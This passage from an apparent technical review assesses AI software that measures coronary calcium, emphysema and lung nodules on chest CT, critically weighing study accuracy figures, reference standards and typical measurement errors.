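Shear, Graby and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy and prognostic utility of artificial intelligence detection*, tested an AI tool that calculates Agatston scores from ungated, non-contrast scans. They studied 291 patients who had a chest CT in 2015, drawn from seven age groups, from under 40 to over 90.

A radiologist first checked the quality of the software's reports and passed 234 (80%), and the published accuracy covers only these. In these patients, the radiologist found calcium in 135 (58%) on re-reading the scans, and the software found it in 134 (57%). The original radiology reports had mentioned it in 17 (7%).

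The 7% is a poor guide to current practice because the original reports predate the American and British recommendations to report calcium on chest CT. Osborne-Grinter and colleagues pooled 11 studies and found that reports mentioned calcium in 57% of the patients who had it (range 19% to 93%).

The software detected the presence of calcium with 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity. These figures are consistent with five false negatives and four false positives, which would give a positive predictive value of 97% and a negative predictive value of 95%. The abstract swaps these two predictive values, probably by mistake.

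Agreement was much weaker on severity (kappa 0.60) than on presence (kappa 0.92). The tool was therefore good at detecting calcium but less dependable for choosing between a moderate and a high statin dose.

If calcium was as common in the patients with the 57 rejected reports as in the rest, about 33 of them had it. Including them, the software gave a correct and usable positive result in 130 of about 168 patients with calcium, or 77%. A clinic that skips the quality check would keep these patients' results, but would be using measurements that a radiologist had reason to reject.

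### Two models tested on large numbers of scans

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunistic Coronary Calcium Screening in the Veterans Affairs National Healthcare* (Hagopian, Strebel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model called AI-CAC. The calcium program in the radiation dose experiment described earlier has the same name. The study used scans from 98 US veterans' hospitals. The model marks coronary calcium without outlining the heart first, then calculates an Agatston score. It was trained on 446 scans in which a cardiologist had marked the calcium by hand.

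The main test compared the model's scores on ungated scans with the scores radiologists reported from gated scans in 795 patients who had both within a year. The model correctly separated zero from non-zero scores in 89% of patients, and scores below 100 from higher ones in 87%. Across four bands (0, 1–100, 101–400 and above 400), the kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.81 on a separate set of 102 scans that the cardiologist had scored directly. The kappa was probably lower in the main test because of the lack of gating and the months between scans, as well as the model's own mistakes.

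The team deliberately kept patients with pacemakers, stents and artificial valves. But the main test needed a gated score for comparison, and radiologists often gave none to patients with stents or previous bypass surgery. The 795 patients therefore probably include few with stents, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles them.

Hagopian and colleagues also ran the model on lung screening scans from 8,052 veterans, and 38% scored above 400. Four cardiologists reviewed 531 of these high-scoring cases and agreed in 527 that the patient had enough calcium to justify treatment. They saw only the slices on which the model had marked calcium, so they were checking for false alarms rather than missed deposits. Mass General Brigham's *AI detects hidden heart disease* also lists the all-veteran population as a limitation, and only 5.9% of the training patients were women.

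Nürnberg, Bernatz and colleagues (2026) describe the second model, DeepCAC2, in *Coronary artery calcification assessment in National Lung Screening Trial CT images (DeepCAC2)*. They trained it on gated scans and applied it to 127,776 ungated scans from 26,228 people in the American trial. Processing failed on 0.2% of the scans. This rate cannot be compared with the 20% in Bath, because a program can finish without an error and still mark the wrong structure.

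In 390 scans, DeepCAC2 agreed with expert scoring with a weighted kappa of 0.844. Its top band starts above 300, whereas Hagopian's starts above 400, so a patient with a score of 350 is classed as high risk by DeepCAC2 but falls in the second-highest band of Hagopian's model.

Both models' scores were linked to survival. Among Hagopian's paired patients, 60% of those with a score above 400 died within ten years, compared with 25% of those with a score of zero. That comparison does not adjust for age, and older people have more calcium. After adjusting for age, sex, smoking and heart disease, Nürnberg and colleagues found that people in the top band had about twice the risk of death of people with no calcium. These results show that the scores are informative about risk, but a program could produce such results even if it misclassified many individual patients.

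### Why the published agreement varies

Results vary between studies partly because the reference standards differ. *Validation of artificial intelligence software for automatic calcium scoring* (Hamelink, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's scores with readers' manual scores of the same chest scans. *Performance of visual, manual, and automatic coronary calcium scoring* tested software on the low-dose CT that accompanies a heart PET scan and used a dedicated calcium scan as the reference.

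| Study | Reference standard | Kappa for risk band or severity |
|---|---|---|
| Hamelink and colleagues | Manual score, same scan | 0.90 |
| Nürnberg and colleagues | Expert score, same scan | 0.84 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Cardiologist's score, same scan | 0.81 |
| Van Assen and colleagues | Visual grade, same scan | 0.74 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Separate gated scan | 0.72 |
| Shear and colleagues | Radiologist's re-reading, same scan | 0.60 |
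| *Performance of visual, manual, and automatic coronary calcium scoring* | Separate calcium scan | 0.5 |

The studies used different score bands and did not all weight kappa in the same way, so small differences in the table mean little. A high kappa against a manual score on the same scan shows that the software can replace manual scoring, but not how close the result is to a gated score, because the person and the software both worked from the same blurred image.

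### Image reconstruction can lower the score

Some newer scanners use deep learning to reconstruct the image, which may change how calcium deposits look before the software scores them. *Feasibility of deep learning-based image reconstruction using TrueFidelity* (Park, 2026) tested GE's version at high strength and found that calcium scores from a plastic model of the heart were similar whichever reconstruction method the scanner used.

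In 113 patients, deep-learning reconstruction gave Agatston scores 14.5 points lower on average than filtered back projection. The 95% limits of agreement ran from 81 points lower to 52 points higher. If those limits hold at a score of 150, a patient with that score on filtered back projection could score from 69 to 202 on deep-learning reconstruction. Four patients moved to a lower risk category, and the other 109 stayed in the same one.

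The shift is small for most patients, but it matters when a score is close to a cut-off. A hospital that switches to deep-learning reconstruction may also see scores fall without any change in its patients. The FDA's 2023 summary for AI-Rad Companion's heart module does not list this type of reconstruction among the methods tested.

Siemens's preference for a soft to medium kernel may not suit every program. *AI-Based Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Coronary Artery Calcification Score* found that a sharp lung kernel gave more accurate AI scores than the standard one, particularly in slim patients with a slow heartbeat. A sharper kernel may restore some of the brightness that blur removes, but it also adds noise. The result applies to the software in that study, so users of AI-Rad Companion should use the soft kernel unless they have tested a sharper one.

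### The main errors and their effect on treatment

| Error | Measurement | Likely effect on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Small deposit missed (false zero) | Too low | No statin, or a long wait until the next check |
| Part of a large deposit missed | Too low | Often none, sometimes a less strict cholesterol target |
| Valve or aortic calcium counted | Too high | An unnecessary statin or too high a dose |
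| Noise counted | Too high | A statin for someone without calcium |
| Stent counted | Too high | Usually none, because the patient already needs treatment |

Software may miss part of a large calcium deposit. In van Assen's 20 patients with the highest Agatston scores, the median volume was 905 mm³ by hand and 760 mm³ by software, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the middle of a large deposit, the small piece of image that the network examines is almost entirely bright and may look more like a valve or metal than an artery. The reader can spot the error on the annotated slices, where part of an obvious deposit is unmarked. Most of these patients would qualify for intensive treatment at either volume.

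**Valves and the aorta.** The ring of the mitral valve often calcifies and lies close to the circumflex artery, so position alone does not always show which of the two contains the calcium. Hagopian and colleagues show a scan on which their model marked calcium in the aortic wall because it had the same angle and thickness as a deposit in the left anterior descending artery. Scrolling up and down a few slices usually shows where the calcium is, because coronary calcium follows a vessel through the fat on the surface of the heart, while valve calcium lies deeper.

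A stent is a metal mesh tube that holds an artery open. It easily exceeds the 130 HU threshold for calcium, but its volume does not indicate how much calcium the patient has. A patient with a coronary stent is already known to have heart disease and needs treatment for that reason, so the reader should disregard the calcium measurement.

**Noise.** The software can count some noise as calcium despite its safeguards. If a grainy scan gives a volume just above 10 mm³, the original slices are worth checking, because noise can give a patient with no calcium a mild grade and a recommendation for a statin.

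**False zeros** are the most serious errors because a zero can be a reason to withhold treatment. Under the American guideline, according to Guideline Central, clinicians can reasonably postpone treatment for some patients at borderline or intermediate risk after a score of zero and repeat the test in three to seven years. But the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) describes calcium scoring as a measurement on a gated heart scan. A zero from an ordinary chest CT is weaker evidence, since blur or a thick slice can hide a small deposit.

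The risk of missing calcium varies by artery. *Automated total and vessel-specific coronary artery calcium (CAC) quantification on chest CT* found that software often missed calcium in the left main, circumflex and right coronary arteries on ungated scans. The right coronary artery moves fastest and blurs most. The overlay doesn't mark missed deposits, so the reader has to look along the arteries on the original slices. If a statin decision depends on the absence of calcium, the patient needs a gated scan.

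Suppose the 66-year-old smoker with the cough has a calcium volume of 130 mm³, which is in the third category under the Siemens default. On the annotated slices, about a third of the marked calcium is on the mitral valve ring. Excluding it leaves roughly 87 mm³, which is in the second category and points to a moderate-intensity statin instead of a high-intensity one. Even a finding of no calcium would not have been a reason to postpone treatment, because the guideline excludes current smokers from that option.

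## Measuring emphysema: method, accuracy and typical errors

Emphysema shows up on CT as unusually dark voxels. Image noise, an overinflated lung or a cyst can also make voxels dark, and a method that uses a fixed threshold counts all of these voxels as emphysema.

### How the software arrives at LAV%

The formula for LAV% is

$$\text{LAV\%} = 100 \times \frac{\text{volume of lung voxels below } {-950}\text{ HU}}{\text{total lung volume}}$$

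A lung of 5,000 ml with 400 ml of such voxels has an LAV% of 8.

AI-Rad Companion uses a neural network only to find the lungs. The software first locates landmarks such as the carina, where the windpipe divides. The network then outlines the five lobes on a coarser copy of the scan with 2 mm voxels, and the software transfers the outline back to the original images. Siemens Healthineers trained the network on more than 8,000 scans and refined it on over 1,000 more from patients with fibrosis, pneumonia or COVID-19. These diseases can make lung tissue so dense that simpler programs leave it out.

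The software then counts the voxels below the threshold in each lobe and in the whole lung. In Siemens's own tests, lobe volumes were off by 1.5% to 3.5%. An error of that size would move an LAV% of 15 by about half a point, so the outline is rarely the main source of error. The company's white paper gives no accuracy figure for LAV% itself.

The software then sorts the result into four bands. The white paper cites no study for the default limits, and other teams use very different ones. The right-hand column shows the bands used in *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans*, which analysed scans from the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial.

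| Band | Siemens default | NELSON analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Below 12.5% | Below 5% (none) |
| Second | 12.5% to 25% | 5% to 10% (mild) |
| Third | 25% to 37.5% | 10% to 15% (moderate) |
| Highest | 37.5% or more | 15% or more (severe) |

An LAV% of 16 counts as severe emphysema in one scheme but falls in the second-lowest band of the other. Hospitals can also set their own ranges, so the percentage is more informative than the colour beside it.

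### How noise can look like emphysema

Suppose every voxel of a healthy lung has a true value of −870 HU, and noise scatters the measured values around it in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of voxels that fall below the threshold is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-950 - (-870)}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{-80}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If $\sigma$ is 40 HU, the threshold is two standard deviations away and the LAV% is 2.3. If $\sigma$ is 80 HU, the threshold is only one standard deviation away and the LAV% is 15.9. The default settings would put this lung in the second band, although it contains no emphysema at all.

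Noise doubles like this when the dose falls to a quarter and nothing else changes. The example is simplified, because real lung contains vessels and airways, is denser at the back when the patient lies down, and has noise that varies from place to place. The percentages would differ in a real patient, but extra noise would still raise them, as it did in the dose experiment by Li and colleagues.

One remedy is to ignore small clusters of dark voxels, because noise tends to produce scattered dots while emphysema makes holes that span many voxels. For the NELSON scans, Siemens added a filter to a prototype of AI-Rad Companion to keep only clusters of at least 50 connected voxels. If each voxel is a 0.7 mm cube, 50 of them fill about 17 mm³, or a hole roughly 2.6 mm across.

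The filter works better on moderate noise than on heavy noise. Each voxel has 26 neighbours, counting those that touch only at an edge or a corner. When 2.3% of voxels are dark by chance, a dark voxel has on average 0.6 dark neighbours, so the clusters stay tiny and the filter removes them. When 15.9% are dark, it has about four, and the dark voxels join into large clusters that the filter keeps. Neighbouring voxels in a real scan also tend to share the same noise, which makes the clusters larger.

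Filtering also discards real emphysema in holes smaller than the size limit. The white paper for the commercial version describes no such filter, and the NELSON team used that version for everything except emphysema. The good repeatability of LAV% in the NELSON scans may therefore not apply to the product a hospital has installed.

### Kernel, slice thickness and depth of breath

A hard kernel raises LAV% because it adds noise. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence–based fully automatic chest CT emphysema quantification* (2020), Fischer, Varga-Szemes and colleagues ran a Siemens prototype on two reconstructions of scans from 141 patients. Both reconstructions had 1.5 mm slices, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can enhance accuracy of CT scans in emphysema* (2020). The average LAV% was 10.0 with a hard lung kernel and 8.0 with a soft-tissue kernel, even though the prototype filtered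 out some of the noise.

In the newest study of these settings, *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification*, Mohamed, Abd El Bassset and El-Shahawy (2026) scanned 31 patients at low dose on one Siemens scanner and reconstructed each scan many times. Despite the title, their main results are average HU values in regions they drew over emphysema, rather than LAV%. The median rose from −996 HU with 0.6 mm slices to −959 HU with 10 mm slices, because thick slices mix the holes with denser tissue. Two of the high-resolution kernels gave medians near −1,045 HU, which is lower than the value for pure air, so the kernel must have shifted the values.

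The team published LAV% at each setting for only one patient. In that patient, LAV% fell from 2.8% with 0.6 mm slices to 0.6% at 1 mm and 0.1% at 4 mm. It rose from 0.2% with the softest body kernel to 3.1% with the sharpest. Image field size made no difference.

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that emphysema measurement is reliable because the Goddard score hardly changed. They calculated this score from the same dark voxels, grading six zones of the lungs from 0 to 4 and adding up the grades. The score was stable because it is coarse. Its lowest grade covers everything up to 5%, so a patient can go from 0.2% to 3.1% and still score as normal.

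Slice thickness had a large effect in a bigger group. Pušeljić, Mohorko and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of slice thickness on quantitative analysis of interstitial lung disease*, used free software to measure the same scans of 53 patients in slices of about 1 mm and about 3 mm, both with a lung kernel. The average volume below −950 HU was 767 ml on the thin slices and 483 ml on the thick ones, or about 19% and 12% of the lung. Siemens's 12.5% limit lies between these averages.

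The paper concludes that thick slices underestimate emphysema, but it had no independent measure of emphysema. These patients had scarred or inflamed lungs, and only six had a diagnosis of COPD. Much of the 767 ml may have been noise from combining thin slices with a lung kernel.

The depth of the patient's breath also changes LAV%, because the lung's tissue weighs the same however much air it holds, so a less inflated lung is denser. Lung density in grams per litre is roughly the HU value plus 1,000, so the healthy lung at −870 HU has a density of 130 g/L. If a shallower breath leaves the lung 10% smaller, its density rises to 144 g/L and its HU value to −856. In the noisier example, this alone lowers LAV% from 15.9 to about 12, which removes the false alarm. In a patient with emphysema, the same shallow breath would cause LAV% to underestimate the disease.

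The Fleischner Society's May 2025 position paper, *The Use of Computed Tomography Densitometry for the Assessment of Emphysema* (San José Estépar, Barr and colleagues), recommends coaching patients to breathe in fully and rehearsing the breath-hold before the scan. Few patients having a routine chest CT get that much preparation. The paper also notes that iterative reconstruction lowers LAV% by reducing noise, by an amount that varies between manufacturers and software versions. The instructions for a Philips COPD program recommend iterative reconstruction and a soft-tissue filter for noisy scans. The program also lets the user change the threshold, so before comparing its LAV% with one from AI-Rad Companion, a reader has to check that both used −950 HU.

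### What counts as the correct answer

Emphysema is a change in the structure of the lung, so lung tissue under a microscope is the most direct reference for CT measurements. Researchers have compared CT scans with lungs removed in surgery or examined after death. San José Estépar and colleagues conclude from this work that the share of lung below −950 HU follows the amount of tissue destruction. They also write that differences between everyday scan protocols still prevent the results from carrying over fully to clinical practice. The comparisons justify the threshold on carefully made scans, but they don't show that a hospital's everyday scans are good enough.

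Radiologists can also grade emphysema by eye. The Fleischner Society's scheme has five grades for centrilobular emphysema, the type that smoking usually causes.

| Grade | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Trace | Holes in less than 0.5% of the worst-affected lung zone |
| Mild | Holes in 0.5% to 5% of that zone |
| Moderate | Holes in more than 5% of that zone |
| Confluent | Holes that have merged into larger areas |
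| Advanced destructive | Widespread destruction that distorts the lung |

The top two grades carry a higher risk of death than mild and moderate emphysema, according to earlier work described in *A radiomics-based logistic regression model for the assessment of emphysema severity*. Radiologists can ignore noise and recognise cysts, but their readings differ. In *Endothelial progenitor cells in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and emphysema*, experienced chest radiologists following a strict protocol reached an ICC of 0.77 for the extent of emphysema, and agreement on its subtypes ranged from 0.42 to 0.93.

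Breathing tests are a third reference. Spirometry measures FEV1, the volume of air a patient can blow out in the first second, and compares it with the total they can blow out, the forced vital capacity (FVC). A ratio of FEV1 to FVC below 0.7 indicates obstruction. These tests don't depend on the scan, but they measure airflow, which airway disease can also reduce.

### How well LAV% matches breathing tests and radiologists

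Fischer's 2020 study of 141 patients compared the prototype's LAV% with the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. The correlation was −0.86 with the lung kernel and −0.85 with the soft-tissue kernel, so patients with more emphysema tended to have a lower ratio. The correlations were almost equal even though the lung kernel gave an LAV% about a quarter higher, so a strong correlation doesn't show that a particular LAV% is right.

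In *Artificial Intelligence-based Fully Automated Per Lobe Segmentation and Emphysema-quantification*, also from 2020, Fischer and colleagues compared LAV% with the four spirometry-based GOLD stages of COPD in 137 patients and found a correlation of 0.88. Among single lobes, the correlation was strongest for the left upper lobe (0.85) and weakest for the left lower and right middle lobes (0.72 each). The left upper lobe also separated mild from moderate COPD most clearly, which is a reason to look at the figures for single lobes as well as the total.

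Siemens employees took part in both studies, and the first used only Siemens scanners. Other teams have found weaker links between emphysema and breathing tests. *Predictive Modelling of Lung Function using Emphysematous Density Distribution* reports a correlation of −0.66 with the ratio of FEV1 to FVC in 99 people, and San José Estépar and colleagues describe the link with FEV1 as relatively weak. Fischer's figures are probably at the high end of what a hospital would find.

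In 2021, Ebrahimian and colleagues, whom Siemens Healthineers cites, compared how well the prototype and two thoracic radiologists separated mild, moderate and severe disease, as defined by FEV1. They used scans of 113 patients with emphysema from GE, Philips and Siemens scanners, all with iterative reconstruction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.77 and the radiologists 0.76.

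The two scores have wide margins of error, from about 0.65 to 0.85, so the study doesn't prove that they are equal. It also could not measure false alarms, because every patient had emphysema. False alarms matter a great deal in ordinary patients, as the software's low specificity in Yacoub's study showed.

### Deep learning and photon-counting scanners

A deep-learning program can use the shape and arrangement of dark areas as well as their brightness, which might help it tell holes from noise. *Comparative evaluation of emphysema quantification* (2025) tested one against the −950 HU threshold in 101 patients with COPD. On soft-tissue images, measurements from the two methods correlated about equally with FEV1, at −0.29 for deep learning and −0.28 for the threshold. Both correlations are weak, since at −0.28 LAV% accounts for only 8% of the variation in FEV1.

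The methods differed on KCO, a test of how readily gas passes from the lung into the blood. Emphysema destroys the surface where this happens, so KCO reflects it more directly than airflow does. Deep learning had a correlation of −0.40 with KCO on soft-tissue images, while the threshold had no significant correlation. The reported p-value of 0.014 fits a sample of only about 36 patients, so many of the 101 may have had no usable KCO result. Deep learning looks promising, but the evidence is too limited to justify replacing the threshold.

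Photon-counting scanners register X-ray photons one by one, which removes much of the electronic noise that older detectors add. Yee's *Ultralow-dose PCCT viable for emphysema assessment* describes a study, published in January 2026, in which Yuan and colleagues scanned 152 patients with emphysema twice on the same day, at average doses of 1.58 and 0.2 millisieverts. The lower dose is about the same as two chest X-rays.

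The radiologists found the low-dose images noisier, but LAV% agreed closely between the two scans, with ICCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for the lungs and individual lobes. Severity grades based on LAV% agreed moderately well with the radiologists' grades, about equally at both doses (kappa 0.73 and 0.75). The small experiment by Li and colleagues had broadly similar results. On this kind of scanner, a very low dose seems to give a usable LAV% in patients who have emphysema.

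Yuan's study can't show how often the low-dose scans would suggest emphysema in healthy people. It also compared two photon-counting scans with each other. Photon-counting scanners produce less noise than conventional ones, so a patient's LAV% may fall when a hospital switches to one. San José Estépar and colleagues advise against mixing the two types of scanner within a study.

### Dark lung that is not emphysema

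The threshold detects air, which can collect in places other than destroyed lung. In asthma and other diseases of the small airways, air can enter the lung more easily than it leaves, so the lung overinflates and its tissue spreads through a larger volume. If the healthy lung at −870 HU expands by 30%, its density falls to 100 g/L and its HU value to −900. With noise of 40 HU, the LAV% rises from 2.3 to about 11, which would count as moderate emphysema in the NELSON analysis. San José Estépar and colleagues warn that researchers have not studied this source of error well.

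Cysts are air-filled spaces with a thin wall. In advanced lung fibrosis they can form rows called honeycombing. The air inside a cyst measures close to −1,000 HU, so the software counts it as emphysema. *AI-based chest CT quantification of interstitial lung disease in idiopathic inflammatory myopathies*, a 2026 study of patients with inflammatory muscle disease, found a correlation of only 0.24 between an AI program's emphysema measurements and the radiologist's scores. Only 5 of the 107 patients had visible emphysema. Having so few cases limits what the correlation can show, but false positives are also most likely in such a group.

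A reader can often tell these causes apart by comparing the marked voxels with the original slices:

- **Emphysema** forms holes without a visible wall, usually worst in the upper lobes of smokers.
- **Noise** appears as fine speckle or streaks. It is often heaviest at the top of the lungs, where the shoulders absorb much of the beam, so an upper-lobe position alone does not confirm emphysema.
- **Cysts** have a wall, and honeycombing lies mainly along the outer edge of the lung beside other signs of scarring.
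- **Overinflation** darkens large areas evenly and leaves no distinct holes.

Overinflation is the hardest of these to recognise on a single scan. A second scan taken after the patient breathes out helps, because trapped air stays in the lung. AI-Rad Companion analyses one series, so it cannot compare the two.

### Why a low LAV% can be misleading

Early emphysema consists of small holes, which the scan blends with the surrounding lung. A hole 2 mm deep contains air at −1,000 HU. If a 3 mm slice combines it with 1 mm of normal lung at −850 HU, the voxel measures exactly −950 HU, and the software does not count it because it counts only voxels below that value. A 1 mm slice could show the same hole clearly.

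The default bands make mild disease even easier to miss. Mild emphysema on the Fleischner scheme fills at most 5% of the worst-affected zone, so it cannot fill more than 5% of the whole lung. Without noise, a patient with mild emphysema would never reach Siemens's 12.5% limit, and many with moderate emphysema would not either. San José Estépar and colleagues confirm that people with visually mild emphysema can have an LAV% below 5. The Portuguese study's cut-off for detecting emphysema was far lower than the default, at 0.5%, but a limit that low would also flag many healthy people on a noisy scan.

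Smoking can also hide emphysema. It inflames the lung and leaves particles in it, which makes the tissue denser. Current smokers therefore tend to have a lower LAV% than people who have quit, so the software may underestimate emphysema in the patients who most need to stop smoking.

Suppose the 66-year-old smoker with the cough has an LAV% of 7, which the results table places in the lowest band. On the original slices, the radiologist sees holes without walls in about a tenth of each upper zone and grades the emphysema as moderate. The report should give the radiologist's grade, because the low percentage is an average over the whole lung and does not contradict what the radiologist sees.

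Even a correct LAV% close to zero does not rule out COPD, because inflammation and mucus can narrow the airways while the air sacs remain largely intact. *Spirometric assessment of emphysema presence and severity as measured by quantitative CT* used Imbio software to compare scans of 194 patients with COPD, taken after they breathed in and after they breathed out. On average, 12% of the lung had low density on both scans, which indicates emphysema. Another 37% was abnormally dark only after breathing out, a sign that diseased airways had trapped air. A single scan at full inspiration would miss most of this air trapping.

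In Ebrahimian's study, adding automated measurements of the bronchi raised the software's score for separating the severity groups from 0.77 to 0.87. *Validation of a method to assess emphysema severity by spirometry* explains that spirometry, the standard test, detects obstruction but cannot show whether emphysema or airway disease is the main cause. The smoker with the cough should therefore have spirometry whatever his LAV%. A normal result would not invalidate the CT finding, since San José Estépar and colleagues cite a cohort in which about 43% of smokers without obstruction had visible emphysema.

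## Finding and measuring lung nodules

Every patient has an aorta, a heart and lungs, but many have no lung nodules. The software therefore has to search the whole lung and classify each small dense spot as a nodule, a blood vessel seen end-on or something else before it can measure anything. It can miss a nodule, mark something that isn't one, or find a nodule and get its size wrong.

### How the software finds and outlines a nodule

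In AI-Rad Companion, detection takes four steps, according to Siemens Healthineers:

1. A neural network outlines the lungs, which limits the search to them.
2. A second network goes through the lungs block by block and scores every suspicious spot. The software drops only the lowest scores, so many harmless spots get through.
3. A third network examines each remaining spot and estimates how likely it is to be a nodule. Spots below a set likelihood drop out.
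4. Two filters remove known false alarms. One recognises pieces of colon, because a loop of bowel under the diaphragm contains air and can resemble lung with a nodule in it. The other recognises calcified bumps that press into the lung, such as bony spurs on the spine. It views each spot in three slices at right angles and takes a vote.

The likelihood limit in the third step controls the trade-off between missed nodules and false alarms. In the company's own test on 316 scans, the software found 93.1% of nodules between 4 and 30 mm, with a median of one false alarm per scan.

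Siemens designed the detector to find solid nodules of 3 mm or larger, and ground-glass and part-solid nodules of 5 mm or larger. Ground-glass nodules look hazy throughout, while part-solid nodules have a dense core inside the haze. The reader has to identify the type, because the software doesn't label it and guidelines set different follow-up for each.

The software outlines a nodule by region growing. It starts from a point inside the nodule and adds neighbouring voxels of similar brightness until it reaches the dark lung around the nodule. The diameters and the volume both come from this outline, but they can lead to different decisions. For example, a nodule of 7 by 5 by 4 mm and a round one 7 mm across have the same maximum diameter, but the first has a volume of about 73 mm³ and the second about 180 mm³.

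### Software as the first reader in lung cancer screening

Most of the newest evidence comes from screening programmes, which scan smokers and former smokers with low-dose CT. Researchers in these programmes are testing software as a first reader, which analyses every scan so that radiologists read only those it does not clear.

The largest advantage for software comes from *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025), which tested Coreline Soft's AVIEW program on 3,678 scans from a European trial called 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. A scan counted as negative if it had no nodule above 100 mm³. An expert panel judged that the software had wrongly cleared 31 scans and the radiologists 407. Nearly all of the radiologists' errors involved nodules of 100 to 300 mm³, which call for a repeat scan. Of the 102 people who needed referral, the software would have missed 3 and the radiologists 12. These figures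 cover only wrongly cleared scans, not the software's false alarms.

The 100 mm³ limit has good support. In *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules*, 0.81% of people whose solid nodules were smaller than that had lung cancer, compared with 0.77% of people with no nodules.

Some small nodules are cancerous, though. Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, checked a commercial program's results against confirmed cancers in 1,252 people from a UK trial. The program detected all 31 cancers but classed one as negative because the nodule was below 100 mm³. They conclude that using the software as first reader does not lead to missed cancers, but under that arrangement no radiologist would have read that person's scan.

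The paper also estimates that radiologists could read up to 79% fewer scans, which looks too high. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same trial and found that the software marked nodules of at least 100 mm³ in 34% of participants, so it could clear at most 66%.

False alarms are the main weakness in other trials. *Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening* (Ledda, Balbi and colleagues, 2026) used cancer diagnosed within two years as the reference standard for 4,104 Italian scans.

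| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 6 of 68 | 7 of 68 |
| Specificity | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Flagged people who had cancer | 6.0% | 13.1% |

The software found about as many cancers as the radiologists, but it flagged roughly 980 people without cancer, while the radiologists flagged about 400. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, software also called more scans positive than the experts did (35% of 779 scans, compared with 19%).

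In the Italian trial, 99.8% of the people cleared by the software had no cancer, but clearing everyone would have given 98.3%. The number of missed cancers is more informative. Of the 68 cancers, the software missed six and the radiologists missed seven. A real first-reader programme would probably miss more than the software alone, because the software has to flag the scan and the radiologist then has to agree. The two steps together would miss 13 cancers if the software and the radiologists missed different ones, or seven if the software's six were all among the radiologists' seven.

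### AI-Rad Companion in the Stockholm screening study

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) is the newest screening test of AI-Rad Companion. Two radiologists read the scans of 990 women who smoked or had recently stopped. They classed a maximum nodule diameter of 6 to 8 mm as intermediate and 8 mm or more as positive.

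The software missed the nodule in 23 of these cases and put another 6 in too low a category, which gives a sensitivity of 86%. It did not miss or downgrade any cancer that doctors had treated by April 2025. But 14 of the women with positive scans had no final diagnosis or treatment by then, mostly because they had small ground-glass lesions. The radiologists had the software's report open while reading, so they may have overlooked some of the same nodules, and the true sensitivity could be lower.

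All 29 of the software's errors became correct negatives when the team reclassified them under volume limits that the European Society of Thoracic Imaging published in 2025. This is plausible because long thin nodules have a large diameter and a small volume. But the team reclassified only these errors, so the result doesn't give the software's sensitivity under the new limits.

The software correctly classed 489 scans as negative, or 49% of the total. The radiologists classed 783 as negative at baseline, so a radiologist would still have had to read the scans of nearly 300 women who had no nodule that needed follow-up.

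### Scores per patient and per nodule

Screening trials mostly score whole scans, which hides how many individual nodules the software misses. Per-patient sensitivity is the share of patients with nodules whom the software flags, and per-nodule sensitivity is the share of all nodules it marks. If the software finds each nodule with probability $s$, and one miss does not make another more likely, its chance of finding at least one of a patient's $n$ nodules is

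$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

With $s$ at 67.7%, the chance is 68% for a patient with one nodule, 90% for two and 97% for three.

In a 2022 study that Siemens Healthineers cites, Abadia and colleagues ran AI-Rad Companion on scans of 40 controls and 103 patients with complex lung disease, such as scarring, COPD or fluid in the lungs. Sensitivity was 89.4% per patient but only 67.7% per nodule, so the software missed almost one nodule in three. This matters if the missed nodule is cancer and the marked one is a harmless scar. Specificity was 82.5%, which is consistent with false marks in 7 of the 40 controls.

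Studies should also count false alarms per scan, because five false marks on a scan take more work to review than one. Chamberlin and colleagues reported all of these measures in *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* (2021). They ran a prototype of AI-Rad Companion on 117 low-dose screening scans with 1 mm slices, and two radiologists then judged its marks together.

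| Measure | Per patient | Per nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 70.8% | 37.8% |
| Kappa | 0.741 | 0.419 |

The sensitivity of 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team counted a miss only when the software reported no nodules in a patient who had at least one. If it marked one nodule and overlooked two others, the team did not count those two as misses. The team also set the software to detect only nodules larger than 6 mm and to report only the five largest, which made the task easier and limited the number of false marks.

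The per-nodule specificity of 37.8% has little meaning, because nobody can count the places where the software correctly marked nothing. The figure seems to come from dividing the 34 patients with no nodules and no marks by the sum of those patients and the 56 false marks. The rate of 0.48 false marks per scan is more useful.

The paper reports 56 false marks among 222 nodules (25%), but its kappa of 0.419 is consistent with these counts only if the 222 includes those 34 patients. Excluding them leaves 188 marks, of which 132 (70%) were real, close to the 67.5% that the Portuguese panel accepted. The abstract mistakenly gives the nodule kappa as 0.846, which is the value for detecting calcium, and Siemens repeats the mistake in its white paper.

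The calcium analysis covered only the 96 patients whose scans were good enough. Besides the ICC of 0.904 for volume, the software detected calcium with a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 96.0%. Chamberlin and colleagues also report that nodule marks and smoking history together predicted lung cancer within a year with a score of 0.942, where 1 is perfect. Only five patients developed cancer, and the team tested the model on the same patients they had used to fit it, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would predict cancer in others.

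### Matching nodules and calculating growth

A nodule's growth is often more informative than its size on one scan. AI-Rad Companion searches for a scan of the same patient that it has already processed and that is at least ten days older than the new one. It aligns the landmarks and lung lobes of the two scans, stretching or tilting one to allow for differences in how deeply the patient breathed. It then pairs nodules that end up close together.

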